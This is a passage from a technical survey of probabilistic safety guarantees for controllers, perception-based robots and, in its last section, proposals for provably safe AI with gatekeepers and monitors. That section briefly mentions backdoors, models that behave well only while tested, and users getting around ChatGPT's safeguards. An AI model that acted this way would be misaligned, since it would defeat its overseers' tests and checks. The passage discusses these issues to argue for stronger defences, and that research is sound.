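The robot adjusts its input u to its exact position, so its next position is the target plus noise, wherever in the cell it started. All points in a cell therefore have the same transition probabilities, and merging them causes no error. Many other methods apply the same input everywhere in a cell, which produces errors that grow with the number of steps. This method also works for requirements without a deadline.

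This method works only if the system's inputs give enough control over its state. The drone on a line has one input but two state variables, so it can't choose both its position and its speed in a single step. Badings and colleagues solve this by grouping two steps into one, which gives the drone two inputs, but the grouped model checks for obstacles only after every second step.

### Intervals from sampled noise

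To estimate where an action leads, the method adds each of N noise samples to the target and counts how many points land in each cell. If k points land in a cell, the lower bound on its probability is the value at which k or more points would land there with probability β/(2N). The upper bound is the value at which k or fewer points would land there with probability β/(2N). This is the standard exact interval for a proportion, with a stricter error rate of β/N. The true probability lies between the bounds with confidence at least 1 − β. For example, if 800 of 3,200 samples land in a cell and β is 0.01, the interval runs from 0.215 to 0.287.

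The calculation assumes almost nothing about the shape of the noise distribution, because each sample either lands in the cell or doesn't. It does assume that the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. A gust that lasts several steps violates the first condition, and wind that picks up in the afternoon violates the second.

The same samples can be used for every action, since only the target changes. But as in other models with many estimated probabilities, the intervals' error rates add up. In a test with a satellite, Badings and colleagues had about 6.4 million different intervals, so they set β to 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ for an overall confidence of 0.95. With Hoeffding's inequality, an interval for this β is only 1.9 times as wide as one for β = 0.01.

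The method also treats a cell as unreachable if no sample landed in it, which is a weakness. By the interval formula with β = 0.01, the probability of landing in a cell could still be as high as 0.0042 after 3,200 samples have missed it. If that cell contained an obstacle and the drone took the same risk 32 times, the total risk could exceed 0.12.

PRISM then solves the interval MDP. If the guaranteed probability meets the requirement, the engineer can use the policy. If even the most favourable probabilities in the intervals fall short, more samples won't help, though a finer grid might, because it allows more actions. Otherwise, the method tries again with more samples.

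To apply the policy to the continuous system, the drone's software finds the drone's current cell at each step, looks up that cell's target, and uses the drone's exact position to calculate the input that aims at the target. The guarantee from the finite model therefore also holds for the system's equations.

### A drone in turbulence

Badings and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal region within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. The drone's state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity. The grid had 25,515 cells, which gave 25,516 states, and the noise came from a standard model of gusts. They started with 25 samples and repeatedly doubled the number to 12,800, while the number of transitions grew from 9.5 million to 24 million. With 3,200 or more samples, the method guaranteed the required success probability of 0.75. A round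 with 3,200 samples took about five and a half minutes.

The drone took a short, narrow path between the obstacles in weak turbulence and a longer, safer one in strong turbulence. Badings and colleagues also built an ordinary MDP that treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. In 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size, its policies succeeded much less often than calculated, while the policies from the interval MDP consistently did at least as well as guaranteed.

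The simulations support the drone's guarantee, but the proof gives it no useful overall confidence level. These tests used β = 0.01 for each interval, and with more than 25,000 intervals the error rates add up to far more than 1.

In another test, a spacecraft had to dock within eight steps. The results show how the gap between guaranteed and simulated success depends on the number of samples:

| Noise samples | Guaranteed | Simulated | Guaranteed, 10 × noise variance | Simulated, 10 × noise variance |
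|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The guarantee is far too pessimistic with few samples, but with 1,600 it comes within 0.03 of the simulated result. One method in SReachTools, an existing toolbox, was too optimistic. It predicted success probabilities of 0.88 and 0.40, but its plans had success rates of only 0.83 and 0.19 in simulation. It fixes all the inputs in advance, so the spacecraft can't react to disturbances.

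### Adding an unknown mass

The drone's equations also contain constants, such as its mass, that an engineer may not know exactly. A push that adds 5 m/s to the speed of a 1 kg drone adds 6.7 m/s if the drone weighs 0.75 kg. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues) extends the method to a drone whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, without assuming that any value in this range is more likely than another.

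The method chooses each input as if the drone's mass were 1 kg, then works out how far the result could be off for any other permitted mass. Each noise sample now yields a box of possible next states instead of a point. The lower bound on a cell's probability counts only the boxes that lie entirely inside the cell, while the upper bound counts every box that touches it. If 700 of 1,000 boxes lie inside and 850 touch, the interval runs from a little below 0.70 to a little above 0.85. The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 comes from the unknown mass, so closing it would require measuring the drone's mass rather than taking more noise samples.

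Badings and colleagues tested their method on a drone flying along a line, computing a guarantee for every starting cell and comparing it with simulations. When the true mass was 0.75 kg, a method that assumed 1 kg gave guarantees that were too high for 6% of the starting states. When the calculation accounted for the uncertainty in the mass, none were too high. The random noise was almost zero, so the test isolates the effect of the mass but provides little evidence of how well the method handles an unknown mass and strong wind together.

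### How the number of cells grows

A grid with 100 cells per axis has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, a million in three and a trillion in six. The six-dimensional drone model was feasible only because its grid was very coarse, averaging between five and six cells per axis. But coarse cells weaken the guarantee, because an action has to work from every point in a cell.

The satellite also had six dimensions, and its grid had 158,125 cells. With 3,200 noise samples, the model had 339 million transitions. With 20,000 samples, it had 560 million and exceeded the computer's 64 GB of memory. Badings and colleagues avoided this by merging cells with similar success probabilities at each step and giving each merged cell the lowest of their values. This keeps the guarantee valid but makes it more conservative. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed success probability was 0.56, while the satellite succeeded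 in 74% of simulations.

Splitting a system into parts can help more. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* models the ten temperatures of a building with five rooms and five radiators. The finest grid had 7,000 cells for one room and its radiator, so a joint grid for all five rooms would have had about 1.7 × 10¹⁹. Badings and colleagues analysed each room separately and treated the heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance within fixed limits. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of rooms, and the finest grid took eight minutes. Without the split, even two rooms on the coarsest grid exceeded the computer's memory. The split works because neighbouring rooms affect each other only slightly. A drone's position, however, depends so strongly on its speed that little could be guaranteed if the speed were treated as an unknown disturbance.

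### Learning the motion from data

The methods so far require the engineer to know the equations of motion, apart from the noise and a few bounded quantities, and the equations must be linear. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) describes a growing group of methods that treat the system mostly as a black box and build the finite model from recorded runs.

Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, build an interval MDP for unknown nonlinear motion. They need noisy records of a state, the input applied there and the state that followed, along with an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly a change in the current state can affect the next one. If the constant is 2, two robots that start 0.1 m apart and get the same input and disturbance are at most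 0.2 m apart one step later. Each observation therefore also limits what can happen at nearby untested points. The resulting policies meet requirements such as "reach the goal and avoid the hazard" with a confidence level the engineer chooses in advance.

The engineer has to justify the assumed Lipschitz bound instead of the exact equations. A finite set of observations can show that a proposed bound is too low but can't prove that it is high enough, because the motion might change abruptly between observed points. A higher bound is safer but constrains the possible motion between observations less, so the intervals get wider.

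Software for such methods arrived late. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that learns abstractions from data, and notes that existing abstraction tools all required an exact model of the motion. Anyone applying a data-driven method to a new system had to reprogram much of it.

### A proof from a function that tends to fall

The second route needs no finite model. A supermartingale certificate is a function V that gives each state a number of at least 0. The number is low where the system starts and high in the hazard, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that V ever reaches a high value λ:

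P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(start) / λ

If V starts at 9, the probability that it reaches 225 is at most 0.04. If the probability were higher, stopping the system at 225 would make the expected V exceed 0.04 × 225 = 9, but the expected value can't rise.

A cart on a track shows how to use this. Let x be its distance in centimetres from the centre. In each step the controller halves this distance, and a random push with average 0 and variance 1 shifts the cart:

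x′ = x/2 + push

The cart starts within 3 cm of the centre and has to get within 2 cm of it without reaching the edge of the track, 15 cm from the centre. The function V = x² has an expected value of x²/4 + 1 after one step. Outside the goal, x² is above 4, so V falls on average by 0.75x² − 1, which is more than 2. V is at most 9 at the start and at least 225 at the edge, so the probability of reaching the edge before the goal is at most 9/225 = 0.04.

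While the cart is between the goal and the edge, V falls by more than 2 per step on average. V can't go below 0, so the cart reaches the goal or the edge in at most 4.5 steps on average. It therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.96.

This proof covers infinitely many positions and any number of steps, and it uses only the average and variance of the pushes. But the bound may be far from the true probability. If no push is stronger than 5 cm, the cart can never get more than 10 cm from the centre, so its actual risk is 0. A certificate that used this limit on the pushes could prove a better bound.

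Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, state the general conditions for a success probability of at least p:

- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount at every step.

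Dividing the cart's V by 9 puts it in this form, with 1/(1 − p) = 25. If the expected value merely doesn't rise, the function is a stochastic barrier function, an older kind of certificate. It proves that the system probably avoids the hazard, but not that it ever reaches the goal.

### Neural networks as certificates

Finding a suitable V by hand is hard for anything more complicated than the cart. Earlier programs searched among polynomials, which worked only if the equations of motion were polynomials too. Žikelić and colleagues use one neural network for V and another for the policy. Training penalises both networks at any test point where the conditions fail. A separate program, the verifier, then checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds a state where they fail, it adds that state to the test points, and training resumes.

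The verifier checks V at the points of a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between, since it can't check every state. Suppose the expected fall in V can change by at most 20 per centimetre, and every state is within 0.05 cm of a grid point. If V falls by more than 1 on average at each grid point, it also falls on average at every state in between. The verifier rejects any V that fails the conditions, so the guarantee doesn't depend on whether training went well.

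Žikelić and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks with a time limit of three hours. The highest success probabilities they could prove were 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. An adapted version of an earlier certificate, trained without a safety condition, proved 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

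They also started from poorly trained policies. When only V could change, the method found no certificate for any of them. When the policy could also change, the method proved guarantees of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task but still failed on the pendulum. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same difficulty in practice, in which engineers repeatedly retrain a policy and try to certify it again without clear guidance on how to improve it. The paper therefore trains the controller and the certificate together.

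Bounds of around 90% are too low for most dangerous machines, but higher bounds are much harder to check. To prove 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 at the start to a million at the hazard, and such a steep function needs an extremely fine grid. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In their example for 99.99%, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser along each axis, which in two dimensions means at least 3,600 times fewer points. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks and refine the grid only where the check fails. With these changes, they consistently verified probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

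All these proofs describe the system only at separate moments, so a fast drone could hit an obstacle between those moments. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) introduced neural certificates for motion in continuous time. These certificates can also prove that a system stays in the goal region after reaching it. One example is a pendulum controlled by a neural network.

A certificate applies to one system with one policy, so a change such as a wet patch on the floor can invalidate it. *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how to reclaim guarantees after such a change. In the cart example, part of the guarantee survives if the track becomes slippery more than 6 cm from the centre, where V is above 36. The old proof still holds within 6 cm, so with probability at least 1 − 9/36 = 0.75 the cart reaches the goal without entering the slippery part.

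### Choosing between the routes

The abstraction method of Badings and colleagues works with an unknown noise distribution, but it needs linear motion and enough control to aim at a target from anywhere in a cell. The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues allow nonlinear motion, but the engineer has to supply the equations, their Lipschitz constant and the noise distribution. Their guarantee has no confidence level c, because the final check uses no data. Both methods assume exact measurements of the system's state, which a robot that relies on a camera does not have.

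An abstraction always returns some bound, which the engineer can try to improve with more samples or a finer grid. The engineer learns little from a failed search for a certificate, because the policy may be unsafe, the network may have trained badly or the grid may have been too coarse. But once a certificate is found, it can be easier to use, because it is one function instead of a model with millions of transitions.

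In both routes, the number of grid cells grows with the number of dimensions. A certificate is a single function however many dimensions the system has, but the verifier still needs a grid to check it. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) outlines a plan to reduce this growth by combining ideas from both routes. Each state of the finite model would be a ring on which a certificate-like function has similar values, instead of a cell in a grid. For the cart, one ring could contain all positions between 3 and 4 cm from the centre, on either side. The number of rings wouldn't depend on the number of dimensions, but someone would first have to find a suitable function.

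## Learned perception in the control loop (from 2022)

A robot that steers by camera usually relies on a neural network to turn each image into an estimate, such as "doorway clear" or "0.3 m left of the centreline". To prove that the robot is safe, an engineer would like to start by requiring that the network's estimates be correct. But a formal requirement on the network can refer only to its inputs and outputs, and its input is a grid of pixel values, whereas whether the doorway is blocked is a fact about the building. The requirement would have to specify which pixel grids show a blocked doorway, and nobody can write that specification.

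Engineers can state some requirements in terms of pixels. A common one is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs only slightly from a given one. A locally robust network can still be wrong, for example if it classifies a blocked doorway as clear in the original image and in all the similar ones. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) note in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* that methods for verifying networks therefore can't establish that the whole system is safe.

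The usual solution models only the network's error rates, not the images or the network itself. Engineers run the network on labelled images and count its answers for each true state in a table called a confusion matrix. The doorway sensor's detection rate of 0.9 and false-alarm rate of 0.2 form a small confusion matrix. The model checker treats the network's answer as a random event and computes the probability that the whole loop of camera, network, policy and motion meets its requirement. Engineers can write this requirement down because it concerns the robot and the hazard, not pixels.

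### Error rates inside the model

DeepDECS, a method by Calinescu and colleagues, builds such a model and synthesises policies for it. In their first test, a simulated robot travels between waypoints and may meet another moving machine. At each waypoint, the other machine is nearby with probability 0.8, and when nearby it is on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts whether the two will collide if the robot continues, and the robot then either drives on or waits and looks again. The robot must avoid a collision with probability at least 0.9 and should also be fast.

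The network recognised 91% of the collision courses and 78% of the safe ones. DeepDECS can also run two checks on each prediction while the robot is working. One tests whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, and the other tests local robustness. Neither check proves that a prediction is right, but predictions that pass are right more often, and the policy can take this into account. With the counts that Calinescu and colleagues report for the confidence check, these are the risks when the other machine is nearby:

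| Prediction | Confidence check | How often | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | passed | 44% | 1.8% |
| safe | failed | 16% | 9.6% |
| collision course | failed | 27% | 46% |
| collision course | passed | 12% | 82% |

A robot that never waits collides with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is too high. If it waits whenever the network predicts a collision course, the probability falls to about 0.028, and the robot waits 0.46 times on average. If it also waits whenever the check fails, the probability falls to about 0.012, but the robot waits 0.81 times on average. DeepDECS computes a range of such trade-offs, including policies under which the robot waits at random, and the engineer chooses one. Using either check gave clearly better trade-offs than using none, but adding the second check helped only a little.

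The second test concerned a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using eye movements, heart rate and other data from a driving simulator study. The policy decides which of three alerts (visual, acoustic or haptic) to switch on, and must keep the expected risk and the expected nuisance to the driver below set limits over a 45-minute trip. There were too many policies to check them all, so a genetic algorithm searched for good ones for five hours, using PRISM to evaluate them.

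In both tests, Calinescu and colleagues also ran the synthesis as if the network were always right. The predicted results then differed from the actual ones, and for the car the synthesis found no policy that met both limits. But DeepDECS treats the measured error rates as exact, so its guarantee has no confidence level for sampling error.

The same approach can verify a finished system. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a 2023 case study in which Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, where a network uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. Because an image has far too many pixels to include in a model, the study replaced the camera and the network with probabilities from a confusion matrix. Scarbro and Mangal use a finite model of TaxiNet from earlier work that has only 16 states: five positions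 relative to the centreline, each with three headings, and one state for failure. A table of 16 states and 16 possible answers is easy to analyse.

### Errors that repeat

DeepDECS assumes that each new prediction is an independent draw from the error table. If the robot waits and looks again, the chance of an error is the same whether or not the first prediction was wrong. But real errors often have lasting causes, such as glare on the lens or an unusual object in the doorway.

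In the doorway example, one "clear" reading lowers the probability that the doorway is blocked from 0.1 to 0.0137. A second "clear" reading lowers it to 0.0017 if the errors are independent, but leaves it at 0.0137 if the second reading always repeats the first. In the latter case, a robot that assumes independence and requires a risk below 0.002 would drive through after two readings at eight times the risk it had calculated. Taking more images wouldn't help, because a camera that takes ten images a second produces nearly identical ones.

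A confusion matrix can't show this problem, because it counts images one at a time. To detect it, engineers would have to record whole runs and compare the errors in successive images. Replacing the error rates with intervals doesn't solve the problem, because after a shared error the probability of a second error is close to 1, far outside any reasonable interval around 0.1.

### A guarantee inside a guarantee

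Intervals do solve the problem of sampling error. Peper and colleagues divide the system's states into tiles and record how often the network's estimate falls into each range when the system is in a given tile. From these counts they compute an exact interval for each probability. The policy and the equations of motion are known, so a program can work out which tiles the system might reach next for each combination of tile and estimate. The result is an interval MDP, for which PRISM computes the lowest probability of success. The guarantee has two levels:

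P_data [ P_run (success) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

In the terms used here, 1 − β is p and 1 − α is c.

In the first test, which used no camera, a simulated agent starts in one corner of a 12-by-12-unit square and has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. It knows its own position but gets only noisy estimates of the waypoint's. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and α = 0.05, the guaranteed probability of success from the starting corner was 0.69. In simulation, the agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs of each of four data sets.

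Much of this gap comes from the tiles. The program must allow for every position within a tile, so the model includes many moves that the real agent never makes. Peper and colleagues found that the model covered all the real behaviour, but only about a fifth of its transitions occurred in the real system. The worst case can include any of the spurious moves at every step.

They also varied the tile size. The guaranteed probability was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide, 0.067 with 0.8, 0.695 with 0.75 and 0.9998 with 0.5. The 0.9998 seems to contradict the 0.69 from the main test, which also used 0.5-unit tiles and the same α. But the guarantee also depends on the starting point, which the paper doesn't give for the tile-size test. The guarantee rises from 0.69 in the corner to 0.84 at a point closer to the waypoint. The paper also describes the noise in two ways, with a fixed variance of 0.5 and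 with a variance between 0.5 and 4. The tile-size test shows how much the guarantee can depend on the grid, but its 0.9998 shouldn't replace the 0.69.

The proof requires all the intervals to be correct at once, but the confidence that they are may be far below 0.95, because the algorithm divides the error rate of 0.05 among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the 576 tiles.

The second test, the benchmark Mountain Car, did use images. A weak car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. One network estimates the car's position from noisy pictures, and another chooses the throttle. PRISM guaranteed success with probability 0.9991 from two states, but in both the car is already climbing the final slope at or near top speed, a few steps from the goal. The paper gives no guarantee for the usual start at the bottom of the valley. Peper and colleagues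 list scalability as their main limitation and say that nonlinear systems like this one are hard to verify because the model easily becomes too large or too conservative.

### Bounding the errors of a whole run

Another approach bounds the size of the network's errors instead of estimating their probabilities. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to compute a bound for new ones. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs and take the 95th smallest of these values as the bound. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 values, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 0.95.

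The method compares whole runs, so the errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. If glare causes the same error in fifty consecutive images, it affects one run's largest error and counts once. The method therefore avoids the independence assumption that weakens the error tables.

A single bound for the whole run can be very loose, because a network may make most of its large errors in a few places. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions and computes a separate bound for each. The total allowed probability that the bounds fail, 0.05, is split among the regions. A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries, using different runs from those used to compute the bounds. The method then computes sets containing every state the system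 could reach if the network's errors stayed within the bounds. A new run stays within these sets with probability at least 0.95, so if they contain no unsafe state, the run is safe with at least that probability.

They tested this on Mountain Car with blurred images and on a model of a small racing car that uses laser distance measurements to take a corner:

| Test | Measure | Bounds by region | Best result with bounds by time |
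|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | total size of the computed sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Racing car | guaranteed distance from the walls | 21.1 cm | 20.0 cm |

The comparison method uses a different bound for each time step. The regions helped only a little on the racing track but a lot in Mountain Car, where the errors depended strongly on the car's position. They also slowed the verification of Mountain Car, from about 48 hours of computing to 256. In 2,000 new runs of Mountain Car, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2% of the time, close to the intended 95%. For the racing car they did so over 97% of the time, so its bounds were looser than necessary.

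The racing car always steers fully left or fully right. When the program can't determine which, it has to follow both possibilities. Their number grows quickly, so Geng and colleagues merge similar ones. With at most 25 left after each step, the calculation took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm. With at most 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm.

Unlike the nested guarantee, this one has a single probability, 0.95, which accounts for chance in both the recorded runs and the new one, so it can't be split into p and c. Raising it requires many more recorded runs. For an error rate of one in a million, even a single region needs at least 999,999, because with fewer the method returns an infinite bound.

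### Shields for imperfect perception

Scarbro and Mangal use error intervals at runtime. They start with a shield for perfect sensing, which lists the safe actions for each state. Because the state is hidden and the network's error rates are known only within intervals, their shield tracks a range of beliefs. It allows an action only if, under every belief in the range, the action is on the current state's list with probability at least β.

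With the doorway sensor whose detection rate lies between 0.8 and 0.95, driving through after a "clear" reading can be guaranteed safe only with probability 0.973, so a shield with β = 0.98 blocks it. A shield that assumed a detection rate of exactly 0.9 would calculate 0.986 and allow it.

They compared several shields on TaxiNet, using error rates derived from real data on the network's mistakes. A policy trained by reinforcement learning proposed the actions, and each run lasted 20 steps. The table gives the results for three shields, each with the threshold that led to the fewest failures:

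| Shield | Left the safe range | Stuck, with every action blocked | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| All readings, exact error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All readings, error intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Intervals reduced the failures, but the aircraft still left its safe range in a quarter of runs, which is far from acceptable. The network misreads the state so often that the shield frequently cannot determine which action is safe. In a pole-balancing test, where each reading almost identifies the state, every shield kept about 97% to 99% of runs safe, and the intervals made no real difference. Improving the network may therefore increase safety more than improving the shield.

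The formal guarantee is weaker still, because the risks from each step add up. With β = 0.95, the bound for 20 steps is 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, while 66% of the simulated runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing 0.95 for the whole run would require β to be about 0.997. The method is also slow because it solves a series of optimisation problems after each reading, and it couldn't handle a test model with 344 states.

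### When the images change

All these error rates and bounds come from previously collected images. The guarantee from Calinescu and colleagues applies only while the test images represent what the system encounters. They give the example of an outdoor system trained in summer and still used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape, and they suggest monitoring for changes and repeating the synthesis with new data.

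Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change of policy from a change in conditions such as snow. A new policy may take the system to different states, which changes how often the network receives each kind of image but not its error rate in any given state. A model with separate error rates for each state can therefore handle a new policy. Snow changes the error rates themselves, so the model remains valid only if the new rates still lie within its intervals.

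As with the delivery robot's night trips, the intervals account only for sampling error. More data narrows them, which can make them less likely to cover a change in conditions. Suppose the doorway sensor detected 90 of 100 blocks. The 95% interval for its detection rate is 0.82 to 0.95, so the guarantee still holds if fog lowers the rate to 0.85. If the sensor detected 900 of 1,000 blocks, the interval is 0.88 to 0.92, and the guarantee no longer applies in the same fog. An engineer who expects fog has to widen the intervals or collect images in fog.

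Geng and colleagues did the equivalent of collecting images in fog. They trained their Mountain Car network on images without blur, then recorded the runs for the bounds with blurred ones. The bounds therefore cover the larger errors that blur causes, but not any change that comes after those runs. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Errors repeat within a run | A new policy visits other states | Images change after data collection |
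|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDECS | not covered | covered only if the error rates for each class stay the same | not covered |
| Interval model of Peper and colleagues | not covered | covered | covered within the intervals |
| Conformal bounds by region | covered | needs new runs | not covered |
| Shield with error intervals | not covered | covered | covered within the intervals |

Peper and colleagues also give a way to check whether a model still fits a new environment. Engineers collect new estimates there, along with the true states. For each tile, the program uses this data to compute a probability distribution over the network's possible error rates, then draws many samples from it. The tile's conformance score is the share of samples that lie within the model's intervals. If the model is valid in the new environment with probability 1 − γ, the old guarantee of success applies there with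 that probability.

The guarantee carries over only if the error rates lie within the intervals in all tiles at once, and the probability of this is at most the lowest tile score. Peper and colleagues report the median score instead, because tiles with little new data get very low scores even if nothing has changed. Their theorem doesn't cover the median. If snow affected 40% of the tiles and their scores fell to 0, the median would still come from an unaffected tile, even though the robot might have to cross the affected ones on every run.

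Peper and colleagues tested the check on the agent with the waypoint. In four data sets from the original environment, the median score was between 0.65 and 0.78. In each of ten other environments, they shifted all the estimates of the waypoint by a fixed distance between 2.45 and 3 units. The agent's success rate in these environments ranged from 51% down to 2.5%, and the score was 0 every time. The score separated the two groups perfectly, but a change that halves the success rate would be obvious from watching a few dozen runs. They left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 units because they couldn't clearly classify them as inside or outside the model, so the test doesn't show how the score responds to smaller shifts.

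## The proposal to guarantee the safety of powerful AI (2023–2026)

The systems in the earlier sections perform narrow tasks, such as delivering mail or balancing a pendulum. From 2023, researchers who feared that people could lose control of highly capable AI proposed guarantees of the same form for much more general systems. M would have to describe how an AI's actions affect the world, and R would have to define which effects are safe.

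### Proof as a condition for acting

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious version of the case. They point out that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are much easier to check than to find. Finding one can mean searching through exponentially many candidates, but a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and the proof that it is safe, as long as the AI doesn't write the checker.

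Computer scientists call a program that comes with such a proof "proof-carrying code", an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to machines, using secure hardware that checks that a formal rule is met before it allows an action. In their example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and spread a virus. Computer chips would not run the group's programs without a proof of safety, DNA synthesis machines would not make the virus, and drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most programs on this hardware will not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code.

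Tegmark and Omohundro claim that this is the only path to controllable AI, partly on the basis of Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI may find it. But a proof can exist and still be too hard to find or too long to write down. A program with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, and in the worst case a proof might have to deal with them one by one. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The argument also treats every possible failure alike, regardless of its probability. The delivery robot may enter the hazard under any policy, so the useful question is how often it does. Tegmark and Omohundro list proofs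 of limits on the probability of failure among the problems that still need research.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave probability a larger role. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components, all of which the delivery robot already has in miniature:

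| Component | What it does | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | describes how the AI's actions affect the world | the table of states, actions and probabilities |
| Safety specification | defines which effects are acceptable | reach the goal without entering the hazard, with probability at least 0.95 |
| Verifier | shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model | a model checker that issues certificates |

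In the formal definition, the world model assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. With finitely many states, this is a robust POMDP. The specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The mathematics is familiar, but the world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters for safety.

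*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a "gatekeeper" that would apply these components. An AI proposes what to do and supplies a proof, and the gatekeeper lets the proposal take effect only if the proof passes the check.

Suppose an untrusted AI submits the policy "always long" for the delivery robot, with a certificate that the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.96. The gatekeeper checks the certificate without solving the model itself, and admits the policy because 0.96 exceeds the required 0.95. If the AI submits "always short" instead, no valid certificate for 0.95 exists, because the true probability of success is 0.9. A gatekeeper works much like a shield, except that the AI does the hard part of the calculation.

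In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to verifying the model itself, but it matters less for a gatekeeper, which checks only the AI's proposal, not how the AI arrived at it. But if a neural network controls a machine directly, the verifier has to analyse that network. Dalrymple therefore planned to adapt powerful models into networks that are easier to verify.

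The guarantee also depends on the world model being right, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If the robot finds a fire door that its model doesn't include, a simpler, trusted controller takes over. Switching off the main controller isn't always enough, because a car that is already moving, for example, still has to be steered. The gatekeeper can also approve a policy for a limited time, which shortens the period the proof must cover.

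### Why they consider testing insufficient

Developers usually test an AI model before release by giving it a set of prompts, or by asking skilled users to provoke unsafe behaviour. Dalrymple notes that such tests can reveal a problem but give little confidence that none remains. Users can try prompts that the testers didn't, or build the model into programs that call it repeatedly. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's developer evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

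Even a very large test could miss some failures. A developer could hide a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding without its trigger. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Attackers also search for the inputs on which a system fails, so the failure rate on typical inputs doesn't limit their success.

Tests can support numerical bounds on failure rates, but these bounds also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Standard statistics give only about 63% confidence in that bound. At 95% confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles. Both bounds assume that later traffic resembles the test traffic, which may stop being true if people learn to drive more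 aggressively around self-driving cars.

A proof doesn't remove this problem, because a world model that includes only polite drivers would be just as wrong. But the assumption about drivers would at least be written into the model, where a regulator could challenge it. Dalrymple and colleagues still want to keep testing as part of a portfolio and use proofs for the systems whose failure would be most dangerous.

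### How the proposal handles probability and ignorance

World models will be incomplete, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to allow for this. One is to list a set of possible human behaviours and require the specification to hold for each, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. In the example of the forklift driver in the side corridor, a robot that had to allow for anything the driver might do could guarantee only 0.9, compared with 0.962 if the driver always gave way. Allowing for more behaviours makes the guarantee more trustworthy but lowers it. If the model allows people to do anything physically possible, including throwing themselves in front of the robot, the robot may be able to guarantee little.

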